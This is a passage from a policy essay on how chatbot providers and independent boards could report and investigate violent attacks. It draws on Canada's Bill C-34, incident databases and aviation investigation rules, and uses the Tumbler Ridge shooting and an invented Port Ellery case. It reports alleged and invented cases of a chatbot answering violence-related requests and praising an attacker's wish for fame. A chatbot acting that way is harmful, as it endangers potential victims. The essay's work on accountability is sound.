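Article 73 is even less likely to apply. It covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps the police assess evidence, and a general-purpose chatbot is not normally one of them. EU negotiators also agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for most of these systems until December 2027. But one of the article's rules would be useful for chatbots. Before telling the authorities about an incident, a company may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

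American regulators require companies to report some incidents without requiring them to admit fault. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, requires companies to report a serious crash if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, whoever was at fault. Makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration when a device "may have caused or contributed to" a death, but under the regulations a report is not necessarily an admission that it did.

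Legislators could write a similar rule for chatbots. When police name someone who has killed people in an attack, a provider would have to file a report if it finds that, in the previous year, the person discussed violence with its chatbot or the provider flagged or banned the person's account. Some reports would cover attacks in which the chatbot played no part, but those are useful for comparison.

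### What Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shootings. It would regulate social media and AI chatbots through a new Digital Safety Commission. A summary by the law firm Torys, *Bill C-34* (2026), puts the maximum fine at 5% of a company's worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. The bill covers chatbots that can simulate a lasting human relationship and have more users than a threshold the government has not yet set, so ChatGPT would probably qualify, but this is not certain.

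A mass killing would not trigger a report under the bill. Section 58 of House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) instead requires each provider to submit a "digital safety plan" covering a period that later regulations will define. The plan must assess the risk that the chatbot will encourage violence, describe the safeguards and explain how the provider handled users' complaints. It must also include:

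- the criteria and processes, if any, that the provider uses to decide whether to tell the police about content suggesting that someone may kill or seriously injure another person;
- the number of times it notified the police, the name of each police force, and the circumstances of each notification.

The Commission would receive all of this, but the provider has to leave the circumstances of any notification out of the plan it publishes. It must also remove anything else about a notification that could prejudice a criminal investigation, even one that has not begun. Section 61 keeps the same information from researchers whom the Commission has approved to study a provider's data. A published plan might therefore read, "We notified the RCMP 30 times and the Vancouver police 11 times," without indicating what any of the 41 users had said.

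These details need care because, in a town the size of Tumbler Ridge, a one-line description of a threat could identify the person who made it, and many of the people reported will never have intended to hurt anyone. But the ban on publishing circumstances has no end date and applies even if the user later carries out the attack and dies. A better rule would let the Commission approve publication once the police no longer saw any harm in it.

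The bill also doesn't require providers to count the cases in which staff considered a notification and rejected it, only the notifications they make. OpenAI's total would therefore have left out its decision in June 2025, which caused most of the anger in Canada. If one company reviewed 1,000 threatening accounts and another reviewed 20, and each reported ten to the police, their plans would show the same number, although the first reported 1% of the accounts it reviewed and the second 50%. The plan should include the number of accounts reviewed, the number of notifications rejected and the main reasons for rejecting them.

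OpenAI's contact with the police after the shootings might not count either, because the duty concerns content suggesting that someone "will commit" a violent act, and the attacker was already dead by then.

Section 17 would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when a provider should notify the RCMP, what information it should supply and how, which would help people judge a provider's decision afterwards. The test in the bill is a reasonable suspicion that someone may kill or seriously injure another person, whereas OpenAI said it had looked for "credible and imminent planning". The guidelines would not be binding. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection from unreasonable search and seizure among the constitutional rights that the bill engages, and a binding duty to send private conversations to the police would be more open to challenge on that ground.

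### A preservation duty for social media only

If a social media company blocks content in Canada because it incites violence or promotes terrorism, section 41 requires the company to keep that content and related data for one year. The duties for chatbots, in sections 48 to 58, include no similar requirement. Section 25 requires every provider to keep records that show whether it is complying with the bill. That requirement might cover parts of the enforcement record, but not necessarily the chat log.

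This looks like an oversight. OpenAI banned the first Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, so a one-year duty to preserve its contents, starting at the ban, would have lasted until June 2026, four months after the attack. Parliament could add such a duty to the chatbot sections and have it start when an account is banned, because a private conversation has no public post to block.

A chatbot version of section 41, if adopted, should not copy it word for word. After the one-year retention period, section 41 requires the company to destroy any data it would not normally keep, unless a judicial order or a police preservation demand requires otherwise. A family preparing to sue may have neither, so the chatbot version should let a provider keep records it reasonably expects to need in a lawsuit or inquest.

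Parliament still has time to make these changes. The House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). Michael Geist, who teaches law at the University of Ottawa, criticises the government for leaving dozens of important issues to later regulations, including how often chatbot providers must report. His evidence on 1 December focused on the proposed ban on social media accounts for under-16s, the reliance on regulations, and online hate (published with Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*).

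MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that one day of testimony remained on 5 December and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. The proposals it describes would delay the age ban, specify what safety plans must cover and change the definition of hate. None would address notifying police or preserving chat logs. The governing Liberals have a majority, so little is likely to change without the support of the minister, Marc Miller, who has said he is open to amendments.

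### How the AI Incident Database works

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, depends mainly on reports that are already public. Anyone can submit a news article or other published document, and an editor decides whether to add it to an existing entry or start a new one. Each entry lists a title, date, short description, the companies and systems involved, the people harmed, and links to the reports. Volunteers or software may also classify the incident by type of risk.

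This arrangement deals well with duplicates. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375* gathers 45 reports about Tumbler Ridge, in several languages, under the date of the attack. The database also groups "variants", similar cases with the same causes, harms and AI system, under the first one reported. A person with direct knowledge can submit a variant even if no newspaper has covered it. Grouping makes sense for thousands of near-identical chatbot errors, but separate killings should have separate entries, because the differences between them may show which safeguards failed.

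Incident database editors mark disputed claims with "allegedly" and "reportedly". They also used "allegedly" in the title of the Tumbler Ridge entry to say that OpenAI did not alert the police, though the company had admitted this within days. Readers therefore see the same word for an admitted fact and for a disputed claim, such as whether the chatbot's replies contributed to the deaths.

According to an editor's note, the database includes the case because of how OpenAI flagged the account and chose its response. A program classified the risk as "governance failure" and the main cause as human. Both labels are defensible for the decision not to call the police, but a researcher searching the classifications for chatbots that gave attackers advice would probably miss this case.

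### Three OECD entries for one attack

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a trial version of an incident monitor. OECD's *AIM* describes it as an automated system for following media coverage. Software finds and groups articles, then generates a summary and a reason for counting the event as an incident.

The OECD has published at least three incident entries on the Tumbler Ridge attack. *OpenAI Detected Violent Intent in ChatGPT User Before Canadian Mass Shooting* (2026) followed the *Wall Street Journal* report in February. *ChatGPT Misuse Linked to Canadian School Shooting Prompts Calls for AI* (2026) came four days later, during the dispute with Canadian ministers. *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026) appeared in September.

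| Entry date | Deaths in the summary | People affected | What the AI system did | Reason for counting it as an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | Eight, and the attacker | General public | Detected unusual events | The chats were "directly connected" to the shooting |
| 25 February | Nine | Children | Generated content and conversed | Use of the chatbot "indirectly led" to harm |
| 2 September | Eight | Children | Generated content and conversed | Lawsuits allege that the chatbot induced violence |

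The victims in these summaries add up to 25, but eight people and the attacker died in the attack. The software also stated conclusions with more certainty than its sources supported. In September, it concluded from plaintiffs' claims in court that there was "a direct link between AI use and realized harm".

Entry dates can also be misleading. OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Aided Florida Mass Shooter* (2026) is dated 11 May 2026, when news of a lawsuit appeared, but the shooting took place in April 2025. A chart based on entry dates would put the shooting in the wrong year.

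The monitor is still useful for showing what the press covers, and it can search far more articles than volunteers can. It is much less reliable for counting attacks or determining what a chatbot contributed to them.

In February 2025, the OECD published a reporting framework so that governments and databases could record AI incidents in the same way. Its 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory for any report, cover the harm and its severity, the people affected, the industry, the data, the model and the task it was performing. A provider could fill in many of these fields from its own records, but the framework creates no legal duty to do so and gives no one the power to obtain the answers.

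### What the Tumbler Ridge entry lacks

News reports and company statements supply nearly everything in the AI Incident Database's entry. Some of its gaps are therefore facts that only OpenAI can fill:

- the version of the model, its hidden instructions and its safety settings;
- how often the chatbot refused, helped or encouraged the attacker;
- the dates of each flag and review, and what each reviewer recommended;
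- whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account;
- the day OpenAI found that account and the day it contacted the police;
- whether OpenAI has tested its newer models on the same conversations;
- whether other users have had similar conversations, and what the company did about them.

Other gaps exist because the entry has not been updated. The description does not mention the attacker's second account, even though O'Leary's letter revealing it is one of the entry's 45 reports. AI Incident Database's *Tumbler Ridge Secondary School community* listed 45 reports in June 2026 and still listed 45 in December, so it includes neither the September reporting on the chat logs nor the judge's order to release them. Editors have many incidents to follow, and a case that develops over many months is bound to be hard to keep up with.

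OpenAI could correct much of this itself, because the database accepts responses from companies. The entry already lists O'Leary's letter and Sam Altman's apology as responses, but neither is an incident report.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation also collects reports from people who saw something go wrong or caused it. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia and killed all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

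The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a form with their name on a detachable strip. At least two analysts read the report and may call the sender. NASA then returns the strip, removes other identifying details and adds many of the reports to a public database. If the analysts see an urgent danger, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it.

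In return, the FAA agrees not to use these reports to punish people. Someone who broke a rule by accident can also avoid a penalty if they report it to NASA within ten days and meet a few other conditions. The system has received around two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is.

The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports about those to the authorities. A similar system for chatbots therefore could not replace a provider's report on a mass killing. It would be most useful before an attack or after a failed one. A safety reviewer might describe a threatening account that a manager refused to refer, or a banned user who kept returning. Other companies could then check for the same weakness.

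However, confidentiality would be much harder to guarantee than it is for pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only about a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly discussed the Tumbler Ridge account, so their managers could probably guess who had reported it even if the report gave no name. To protect employees' identities, the organisation receiving the reports would have to combine similar cases from several companies and sometimes wait months before publishing them.

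Bill C-34 includes a modest version of this protection. Employees could write to the Digital Safety Commission about their company and ask for their identity to be kept confidential, though the responsible minister could still obtain it in some circumstances. The Commission would also have the power to fine their employer. This arrangement suits reports of wrongdoing, but staff may be less willing to tell an enforcer about their own mistakes.

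### Proposals for better AI reports

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase proposed filling the gaps between these systems by combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports and reports from the public. This would suit violent attacks well because the provider has the chat log and the enforcement record, but a reviewer may know about a disagreement that the official record omits, and a relative may know how the attacker talked about the chatbot at home.

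In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identified seven choices governments have to make, including who reports, who receives the reports, whether near misses count and what happens afterwards. Their work suggests that governments shouldn't expect one system to do everything, because a regulator needs names and proof to punish companies but needs people to speak freely to learn about hazards.

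*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, 2025) comes closest to describing the information needed after an attack. It argues that public information is not enough to explain incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Investigators also need activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. The same argument applies to ordinary chatbots, although an attacker's chat log raises harder privacy problems than a log of an agent's mistaken purchase.

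Under these proposals, a provider must still decide in many cases whether its product contributed to an attack. Reports would be more complete if providers had to file once they found certain facts. Providers could then record any disagreement about the cause without having to settle it.

### What a provider should report

The following example uses the invented Port Ellery attack, with more invented figures for the conversations. The regulator would receive the whole report and could publish the parts marked for everyone.

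| Field | Port Ellery report | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Three people killed at a ferry terminal on 3 May; attacker dead | Everyone |
| Accounts | One account, used from 12 January to 2 May; police have confirmed the owner; search for others continues | Everyone |
| Enforcement record | Flagged and left open on 20 March; on 2 April a reviewer recommended telling the police and a manager decided not to | Everyone, but only the regulator should see names and notes |
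| Police contact | None before the attack; provider called on 4 May | Everyone |
| Model record | Exact version, hidden instructions and safety settings; copy preserved | Everyone for the version; regulator for the rest |
| Conversations | 31 requests related to violence or the terminal: 12 refused, 6 partly answered, 13 fully answered; one reply praised the wish to be remembered | Everyone for the counts; regulator for the text |
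| Views on cause | Provider has not reached a view; a victim's family blames the chatbot's encouragement; no official finding | Everyone |
| Similar cases | Search of other accounts found four with the same pattern; staff are reviewing them | Everyone for the number |
| Changes | None yet; tests of the current model begin on 12 May | Everyone, without details that would help users avoid safeguards |
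| Information withheld | One fact, at the written request of police, until 4 June | Everyone |

Counts of refusals and answers would let researchers compare attacks without reading the logs. For a fair comparison, every provider would have to count the same way. If a user asked the same question five times and the chatbot answered on the fifth, one company might report four refusals and one answer, while another reported a single answer. The form should ask for both the number of attempts and the final result, since both matter.

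A single "cause" field would force an editor to choose between the company's account and the families'. Recording each party's account, with its date and evidence, would be more accurate. An editor could later add the findings of a court or an independent investigation without deleting the earlier accounts.

If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it may bar a provider from including conversation counts in a voluntary report. In that case, the provider should mark that field "withheld for legal reasons" and submit the rest of the report.

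A provider can already send the public version of its report to the AI Incident Database without any change in the law. The provider should give the attack one reference number and put it on every later report, correction and court notice. An editor or a program could then tell that a news story in February and a lawsuit in September concern the same attack.

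## Who should investigate, and what the report should contain

A provider that reports to a regulator is describing its own conduct, so someone independent still has to check its account and find out how the attack came about. That means questioning the company's staff, the police and people who knew the attacker. Air accident investigators have done similar work for decades, under rules that almost every country accepts.

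### How an air accident investigation works

Those rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, administers the treaty. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) makes prevention the "sole objective" of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. Every country must give the job to an authority independent of its aviation regulator, because the regulator's own mistakes may have contributed to the crash.

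The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. The countries where it was registered, designed and built, and the airline's home country, may each send a representative. When a Boeing crashed off Indonesia in 2018, Indonesian investigators led the investigation and American ones took part.

Air crash investigators have 30 days to produce a preliminary report, which sets out facts without drawing conclusions. The lead country may keep this report confidential, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. The investigators later send a draft of the final report to the other countries involved. They must then amend the draft to reflect the comments they receive or attach those comments, as AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023) explains. The final report should be public within 12 months. If it is late, the investigators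 publish a statement on each anniversary of the crash, according to IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026).

An NTSB investigator-in-charge can invite companies to join an investigation as "parties". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Parties to the investigation* limits this role to organisations that are connected to the accident and can supply technical experts. Only the Federal Aviation Administration has a right to take part. A company's representatives should not have been directly involved in the accident, and they can't be the company's lawyers or insurers. The company also signs an NTSB form agreeing to follow the staff's directions and not to withhold relevant information. Parties help establish the facts, but only the board decides the probable cause.

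In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published details from the car's data and blamed the driver. Tesla said it had withdrawn by choice. A chatbot provider might similarly be tempted to publish a few favourable replies from a chat log.

A law on AI investigations should require providers to answer the investigators' recommendations. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer recommendations addressed to the department within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, but companies have no such duty. In 2017 the board sent recommendations on driver-assistance systems to six carmakers, and in February 2020 its chairman complained that Tesla alone had not replied after 881 days.

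### The bargain over evidence

Pilots accepted cockpit microphones partly because the law limits how others can use the recordings. Under section 1114 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the NTSB may not publish any part of a cockpit recording. But it must publish the parts of the transcript it decides are relevant to the accident, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. Employees who release this material without permission can face discipline, according to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019).

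Under section 1154 of the same title of the U.S. Code, people who sue an airline generally cannot use discovery to get the recording or the unpublished parts of the transcript. A judge can make an exception after examining the material in private, if the published parts are not enough for a fair trial and the rest is necessary. If the judge then admits the material as evidence, it has to stay under seal.

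The U.S. Code separately protects the board's conclusions by barring the use of any part of a board report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. But the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applies this ban only to the report containing the board's determinations, such as the probable cause. A widow suing an airline can use the investigators' measurements of a broken part, but not the board's opinion that the part caused the crash. The ban does not apply to criminal trials.

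Countries differ on whether to publish witness interviews from accident investigations. South Africa's Civil Aviation Regulations, which follow ICAO's approach, reserve witness statements and recordings for the investigation unless a court finds that the case for disclosure outweighs the likely harm to that or future investigations. In the United States, the NTSB routinely publishes interview transcripts.

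A similar bargain for chatbots might look like this:

| Evidence in aviation | American rule | Chatbot equivalent | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit recording | The NTSB may not publish it; a judge can let a litigant hear it | The full chat log | Investigators read all of it but do not publish it; police and courts can still get it from the provider |
| Relevant parts of the transcript | The NTSB must publish them | Exchanges that bear on the attack | Investigators publish them with redactions |
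| Maintenance records and other company documents | Litigants can use them | Enforcement record, model record, staff messages from before the attack | Litigants can use them, whether or not investigators hold a copy |
| Interviews with investigators | The NTSB usually publishes them | Interviews with safety reviewers and managers | Litigants cannot use them unless a judge makes an exception; investigators publish the substance without names |
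| Probable cause | Litigants cannot use it in damages suits | The investigators' conclusions | The same |

The clearest rule should be that giving a safety investigator company documents from before the attack does not shield them from lawsuits. If OpenAI could protect its reviewers' notes from June 2025 that way, the Tumbler Ridge families could lose some of their best evidence. The protection should cover only what people tell investigators after the attack. A reviewer who wanted to call the police, or a manager who decided against it, will speak more freely if a plaintiff's lawyer can't use the answer in court.

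Keeping interviews confidential also has a drawback, because a manager could give investigators one explanation and a jury another. A sensible safeguard would be for a judge to review the interview privately, as judges already do with cockpit recordings, and release it if the contradiction mattered to the case.

Courts protect cockpit recordings so that pilots will continue to accept being recorded. That reason doesn't apply to the chat log of a dead attacker, whose future cooperation investigators don't need. The reasons to withhold parts of the log are other people's privacy and the risk of imitation, and neither justifies keeping it from the families' lawyers.

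### Crimes, servers and changing models

An attack is a deliberate crime, and aviation's rules were not written for shootings. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2010) excludes injuries "inflicted by other persons" from its definition of an accident. But when the FBI takes over the investigation of a deliberate crash, the NTSB may continue its own work.

Safety investigators have nevertheless studied deliberate killings well. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot flew an airliner into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Within two days, a prosecutor announced that the crash was deliberate. The French investigation authority, the BEA, spent a year studying why nobody had stopped a man with a serious mental illness from flying. It found that doctors who knew of his illness had not told the authorities, and it recommended clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality to protect the public.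 OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice about whether to make a referral.

The Dutch Safety Board can investigate almost any kind of disaster. After a man shot six people dead at a shopping centre in Alphen aan den Rijn in April 2011, the board examined how he had obtained a gun licence despite a psychiatric history, while the police and prosecutors dealt with the crime itself. Its report, published that September, recommended stricter checks.

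Getting the evidence is harder because the provider holds it. Investigators can take a crashed plane's flight recorder to their own laboratory, but after an attack involving a chatbot they receive whatever the provider exports. Hashes can show that nobody has altered the export since, but investigators also need to watch staff run the searches, run some themselves, and question the engineers who know where else records might be. They will need the company's help, as the NTSB needed Tesla's to decode data from its cars. Making the provider a party to the investigation, under the investigators' control, therefore seems better than shutting it out.

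Models also change much faster than aircraft. An airliner may fly for 30 years, so a recommendation about a faulty part is still useful a year after the crash. A report on GPT-4o published a year after the Tumbler Ridge attack could describe faults in a product that hardly anyone still uses. Investigators should therefore compare the preserved model with its successors and publish urgent recommendations as soon as they have the evidence to support them. Other parts of the system probably change more slowly, such as the threshold for alerting police, the number of reviewers, and the way the company catches banned users who return.

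Finally, investigators can't establish a dead attacker's reasons the way a metallurgist can show that a bolt broke, and a chatbot may not be the main influence. In October 2026 American authorities charged a 30-year-old from Washington state in connection with the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Holliday, *‘I shot them’*, 2026). Defence lawyers say that the accused and the killer sent almost 74,000 texts between 1 August 2025 and the day of the attack (The Canadian Press, *A timeline before and after mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, B.C*, 2026). That is about 380 a day. Whatever a jury decides, an investigator who read only the ChatGPT logs would have a very incomplete picture of those six months.

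### Sharing evidence with the police

Police and safety investigators often need the same records. In August 2015 a jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham in southern England, killing 11 people. Sussex Police asked the High Court for material held by Britain's air accident investigators. The judges let the police have cockpit film but not the pilot's statements to the investigators, because they thought people would be less candid in future investigations if the police could obtain such statements. A jury later acquitted the pilot of manslaughter.

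After an attack involving a chatbot, police can get the provider's records with a warrant, and safety investigators can work from an identical copy. Each can share the facts it discovers with the other. But the safety investigators should not share what a safety reviewer tells them in an interview unless a court orders it or someone's life is in danger. Police should be the first to interview anyone likely to testify at a criminal trial, so that the safety investigators' questions do not affect the witness's memory of events.

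It helps to settle this before an attack. French air accident investigators have a standing agreement with the justice ministry, which BEA's *Recueil textes reglementaires* (2020) lists as an "advance arrangement", and EU law requires every member state to make one. In the United States, other agencies may investigate an accident in parallel and should coordinate with the NTSB, but the Code of Federal Regulations bars them from taking part in the NTSB's decision on probable cause. This separation protects both the public and the investigation, because a prosecutor seeking a conviction should not decide what the safety lesson is.

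### Buffalo, the cyber board and Southport

Governments have tried at least three other ways of investigating technology companies after a disaster.

| | New York attorney general | Cyber Safety Review Board | Southport Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket in May 2022; ten people killed | Theft of American officials' email from Microsoft's cloud in 2023 | Knife attack on a children's dance class in July 2024; three girls killed |
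| Powers | Subpoenas | None; companies cooperated voluntarily | Could compel witnesses and documents in Britain |
| Duration | Five months from the attack | Under eight months from the start of the review | First report nine months after the inquiry opened, 20 months after the attack; second due in spring 2027 |
| Main findings about companies | 4chan helped to radicalise the gunman; platforms were slow to remove copies of his video | Microsoft could have prevented the theft and had an inadequate security culture | Failings in online safeguards, including on knife sales; detailed work on social media still to come |

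Letitia James, New York's attorney general, ran the fastest investigation and had strong powers. Her staff had the companies' records, so her report could distinguish between them. For example, Twitch cut off the gunman's live broadcast within two minutes of the first shots, while copies stayed up for much longer elsewhere. She also published while the criminal cases were still open, six weeks before the gunman pleaded guilty to state charges. But an attorney general can sue the companies she investigates, which gives their staff a strong reason to say as little as possible. James was also up for election three weeks after publishing the report, which she used to call for new laws. These are good reasons to want another investigator as well, though not to distrust her facts.

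The Cyber Safety Review Board was the closest American imitation of the NTSB in computing. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 with about 15 members from government and industry. Its third report, on Microsoft, shows how much an investigator can achieve without subpoenas. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers probably obtained a crucial key. It later realised that it had no evidence for part of that explanation, but corrected the post only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it, which few outsiders could have known to do.

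But Microsoft had a strong interest in cooperating because it sells a lot of software to the American government. A chatbot company facing dozens of lawsuits might decline. Some of the board's members also worked for Microsoft's competitors. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the members while the board was investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, and that inquiry never produced a report. The board existed under an executive order, so the administration could end it without a vote in Congress.

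The Southport inquiry had the widest scope. The attacker had pleaded guilty before it opened, so it did not risk prejudicing a trial. Its chair, Sir Adrian Fulford, looked at the police, schools, health services, the attacker's parents and technology companies, and concluded that the attack "could have been, and it should have been, prevented" (The Lead's *Victims at the heart of a damning inquiry*). The first report is 760 pages long (Local Government Lawyer's *Southport Inquiry finds fundamental failure*) and focuses particularly on X and Amazon (Tech Policy Press' *UK Inquiry Into Southport Mass Stabbing Addresses Role of Tech Platforms*). A minister told Parliament that the attacker had got around safeguards meant to stop him buying weapons (UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament*).

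The Southport inquiry's best feature is its breadth, because an inquiry that looked only at X would have missed years of failures by public bodies. But its detailed work on the internet and social media will come in the second phase, nearly three years after the attack. Its legal powers may also have been insufficient. Kingsley Napley's *The Southport Inquiry recommends extending powers under the Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that the inquiry recommended stronger powers to make social media companies supply information.

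### When the company investigates itself

A provider has to investigate its own conduct even if others investigate too. Its staff understand the systems, can start within hours, and may find a fault that is still putting people at risk. An outside board would take weeks to learn where the records are. But a company that expects lawsuits will usually have its lawyers run the review and keep the results confidential, and employees are unlikely to be frank about a manager who decides their pay.

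Hiring an outside law firm helps somewhat. The lawyers' report on Cruise was candid enough to embarrass the company that paid for it. But the client normally decides what the lawyers examine and whether anyone else sees the result. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and then reinstated him, the company hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published only a short summary, so outsiders could not check whether the evidence supported the conclusions.

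Where no public body can investigate, the families' lawyers and the company could jointly choose an investigator, perhaps a retired judge with a technical team. The company would pay the whole fee in advance, open its records, and make staff available for interview. It could correct factual errors and ask for private details to be removed, but it could not veto publication. If it withheld a record, the investigator could say so in the report. A company could back out of such a contract more easily than it could defy a subpoena, but backing out publicly would be embarrassing.

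### An investigation board for AI

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modeled partly on the NTSB. A year later Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, who study the ethics of robotics, argued that robots should carry an "ethical black box" to record what they sense and decide. If someone keeps them, a chatbot's chat log and model record could provide most of the same kind of information.

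Mass killings involving chatbots are too rare to occupy a permanent board, but the board could also examine suicides, large frauds and break-ins by AI agents. Alternatively, governments could add AI to the responsibilities of an existing body. A general safety board can evidently learn enough about computing to be useful, since the Dutch Safety Board published a report in 2021 on security holes in Citrix software.

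A separate inquiry would still be useful when the police, regulators and courts are already investigating, because they do so for their own purposes. If OpenAI settles the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, for example, there may never be a public finding on why its staff did not call the police. A more serious concern is that another inquiry would burden grieving families, so a board should use the evidence families have already given instead of asking for it again.

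A third difficulty is getting candid testimony. While Florida is considering criminal charges against OpenAI, no promise about damages suits will persuade a cautious lawyer to let an employee speak freely. A better law can't fully solve this, because immunity for everyone would let real crimes go unpunished. Investigators can at least subpoena the documents, and in the Tumbler Ridge case the documents from June 2025 are probably more useful than anyone's memory of them.

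A Canadian board would have little power over a company in San Francisco. Annex 13 offers a workable answer, in which the country where the harm occurred leads the investigation and the country where the product was made takes part. A Canadian investigator could ask an American counterpart to obtain OpenAI's records, but that counterpart would need subpoena powers, and the United States seems unlikely to create such a body soon.

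A statute would not guarantee independence either. Congress created the NTSB and gave its members fixed terms, yet President Trump dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in 2025. Even so, a statute makes it much harder to shut down an investigation halfway through. A board with subpoena power, full-time investigators and the evidence rules described above would be better than the alternatives, and governments should set one up before the next attack.

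### Will anyone examine OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge?

An inquest will probably do this to some extent. On 3 March 2026 British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered one into all nine deaths. A jury of five to seven people will hear evidence in public and can make recommendations, according to the BC Coroners Service. CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026) reports that the inquest will consider how online platforms, AI companies and the police share information, along with mental health care and access to guns. Baidwan called it "not a fault-finding process", so it is the closest thing to a safety investigation in this case so far.

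The coroner also said that he cannot compel OpenAI to take part, though he expects most businesses to cooperate because it is in their interests. He could ask a judge in California for an order under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, which lets American judges order people to give evidence for use in a foreign tribunal. But the judge might decide that an inquest does not qualify.

No date for the inquest had been made public by early December. Baidwan said that the inquest would not join the backlog and might not need to wait for the police. But he said this seven months before the arrest in Washington state, and the trial in that case is not expected until 2027. Inquests in the province can be very slow. Coyne (2026) reported in *B.C. coroner calls inquest into RCMP shooting death on Vancouver Island* that the coroners' service called an inquest in November 2026 into a police shooting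 from July 2021.

A public inquiry could investigate in more depth. In March the public safety minister, Nina Krieger, did not rule one out but warned that running several processes at once could traumatise families again. By July she was waiting for the police investigation and the inquest before deciding, according to the Daily Hive opinion article *Before suing OpenAI, B.C. Government needs to look in the mirror*.

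British Columbia is a poor choice to set the terms of that inquiry alone. It is suing OpenAI, and the inquiry would also examine the province's own police oversight, schools and health services. A joint federal and provincial inquiry under an independent judge would be more credible. Canada held a joint inquiry after a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia in April 2020, though that inquiry did not report until March 2023.

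OpenAI could write to the coroner now, without waiting for any of this, and offer the enforcement record, the model record and the people who took part in the June 2025 decision. A policy executive who took no part in it would be much less useful. The inquest is also a good place for the company to pursue its own questions about local policing and mental health care.

### The contents of the final report

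Investigators have to define what they mean by a cause. ICAO defines causes as actions, omissions, events and conditions that "led to the accident", and says that identifying one does not imply fault. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau is more exact, calling something a contributing factor if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious. It has a separate category for other factors that increased risk. That category is useful for chatbot cases because investigators may be sure that a reply was dangerous without being able to show that it changed what the attacker did.

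Investigators also have to be careful about what they conclude from tests of the model. Suppose they run a conversation 1,000 times on a newer version and never see the dangerous reply. If the true rate were 0.3%, they would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05), and a million similar conversations would produce about 3,000 such replies. They can therefore report that the reply has become rare, but not that the company has eliminated it.

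For the invented Port Ellery attack, with some further invented findings, the report might have these six parts:

1. Chronology. This part lists every relevant event, with its time and source, from the man's first trouble at work to the provider's latest correction. It includes what his employer, doctors and the police knew, and marks any date that someone disputes.

2. Model behaviour. The investigators identify the model version, hidden instructions and safety settings, and count the 12 refusals, 6 partial answers and 13 full answers. They print the relevant exchanges with redactions. When they reran the conversation of 14 March, the preserved model praised the man's wish for fame in 380 of 1,000 runs, and the current model in none.

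3. Flags and decisions. For the flag on 20 March and the review on 2 April, the report gives the rule in force, what each employee could see, what they recommended and who overruled whom. It identifies people by job title. It also says how many similar accounts the team handled that month, so that readers do not judge the decision by the one case that ended in murder.

4. Contributing factors. The investigators conclude that the manager's decision not to tell the police increased the risk, but they cannot say that a call would probably have prevented the attack. They reach the same view of the chatbot's praise. They find that the van was a contributing factor, because without it the man probably could not have reached the terminal with his weapons. The families and the provider can attach their disagreements.

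5. Limits of the evidence. This part lists lost records, people who refused interviews, and passages withheld, with the reason for each and the name of whoever asked. It explains that the reruns show how the model tends to behave, not how the man understood its reply.

6. Changes made. Each change has a date and the result of a test, including any change that failed. Each recommendation names the company or public body that should act on it and gives 90 days for an answer, which the investigators will publish even if it is a refusal.

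## A disclosure timetable, worked through on one attack

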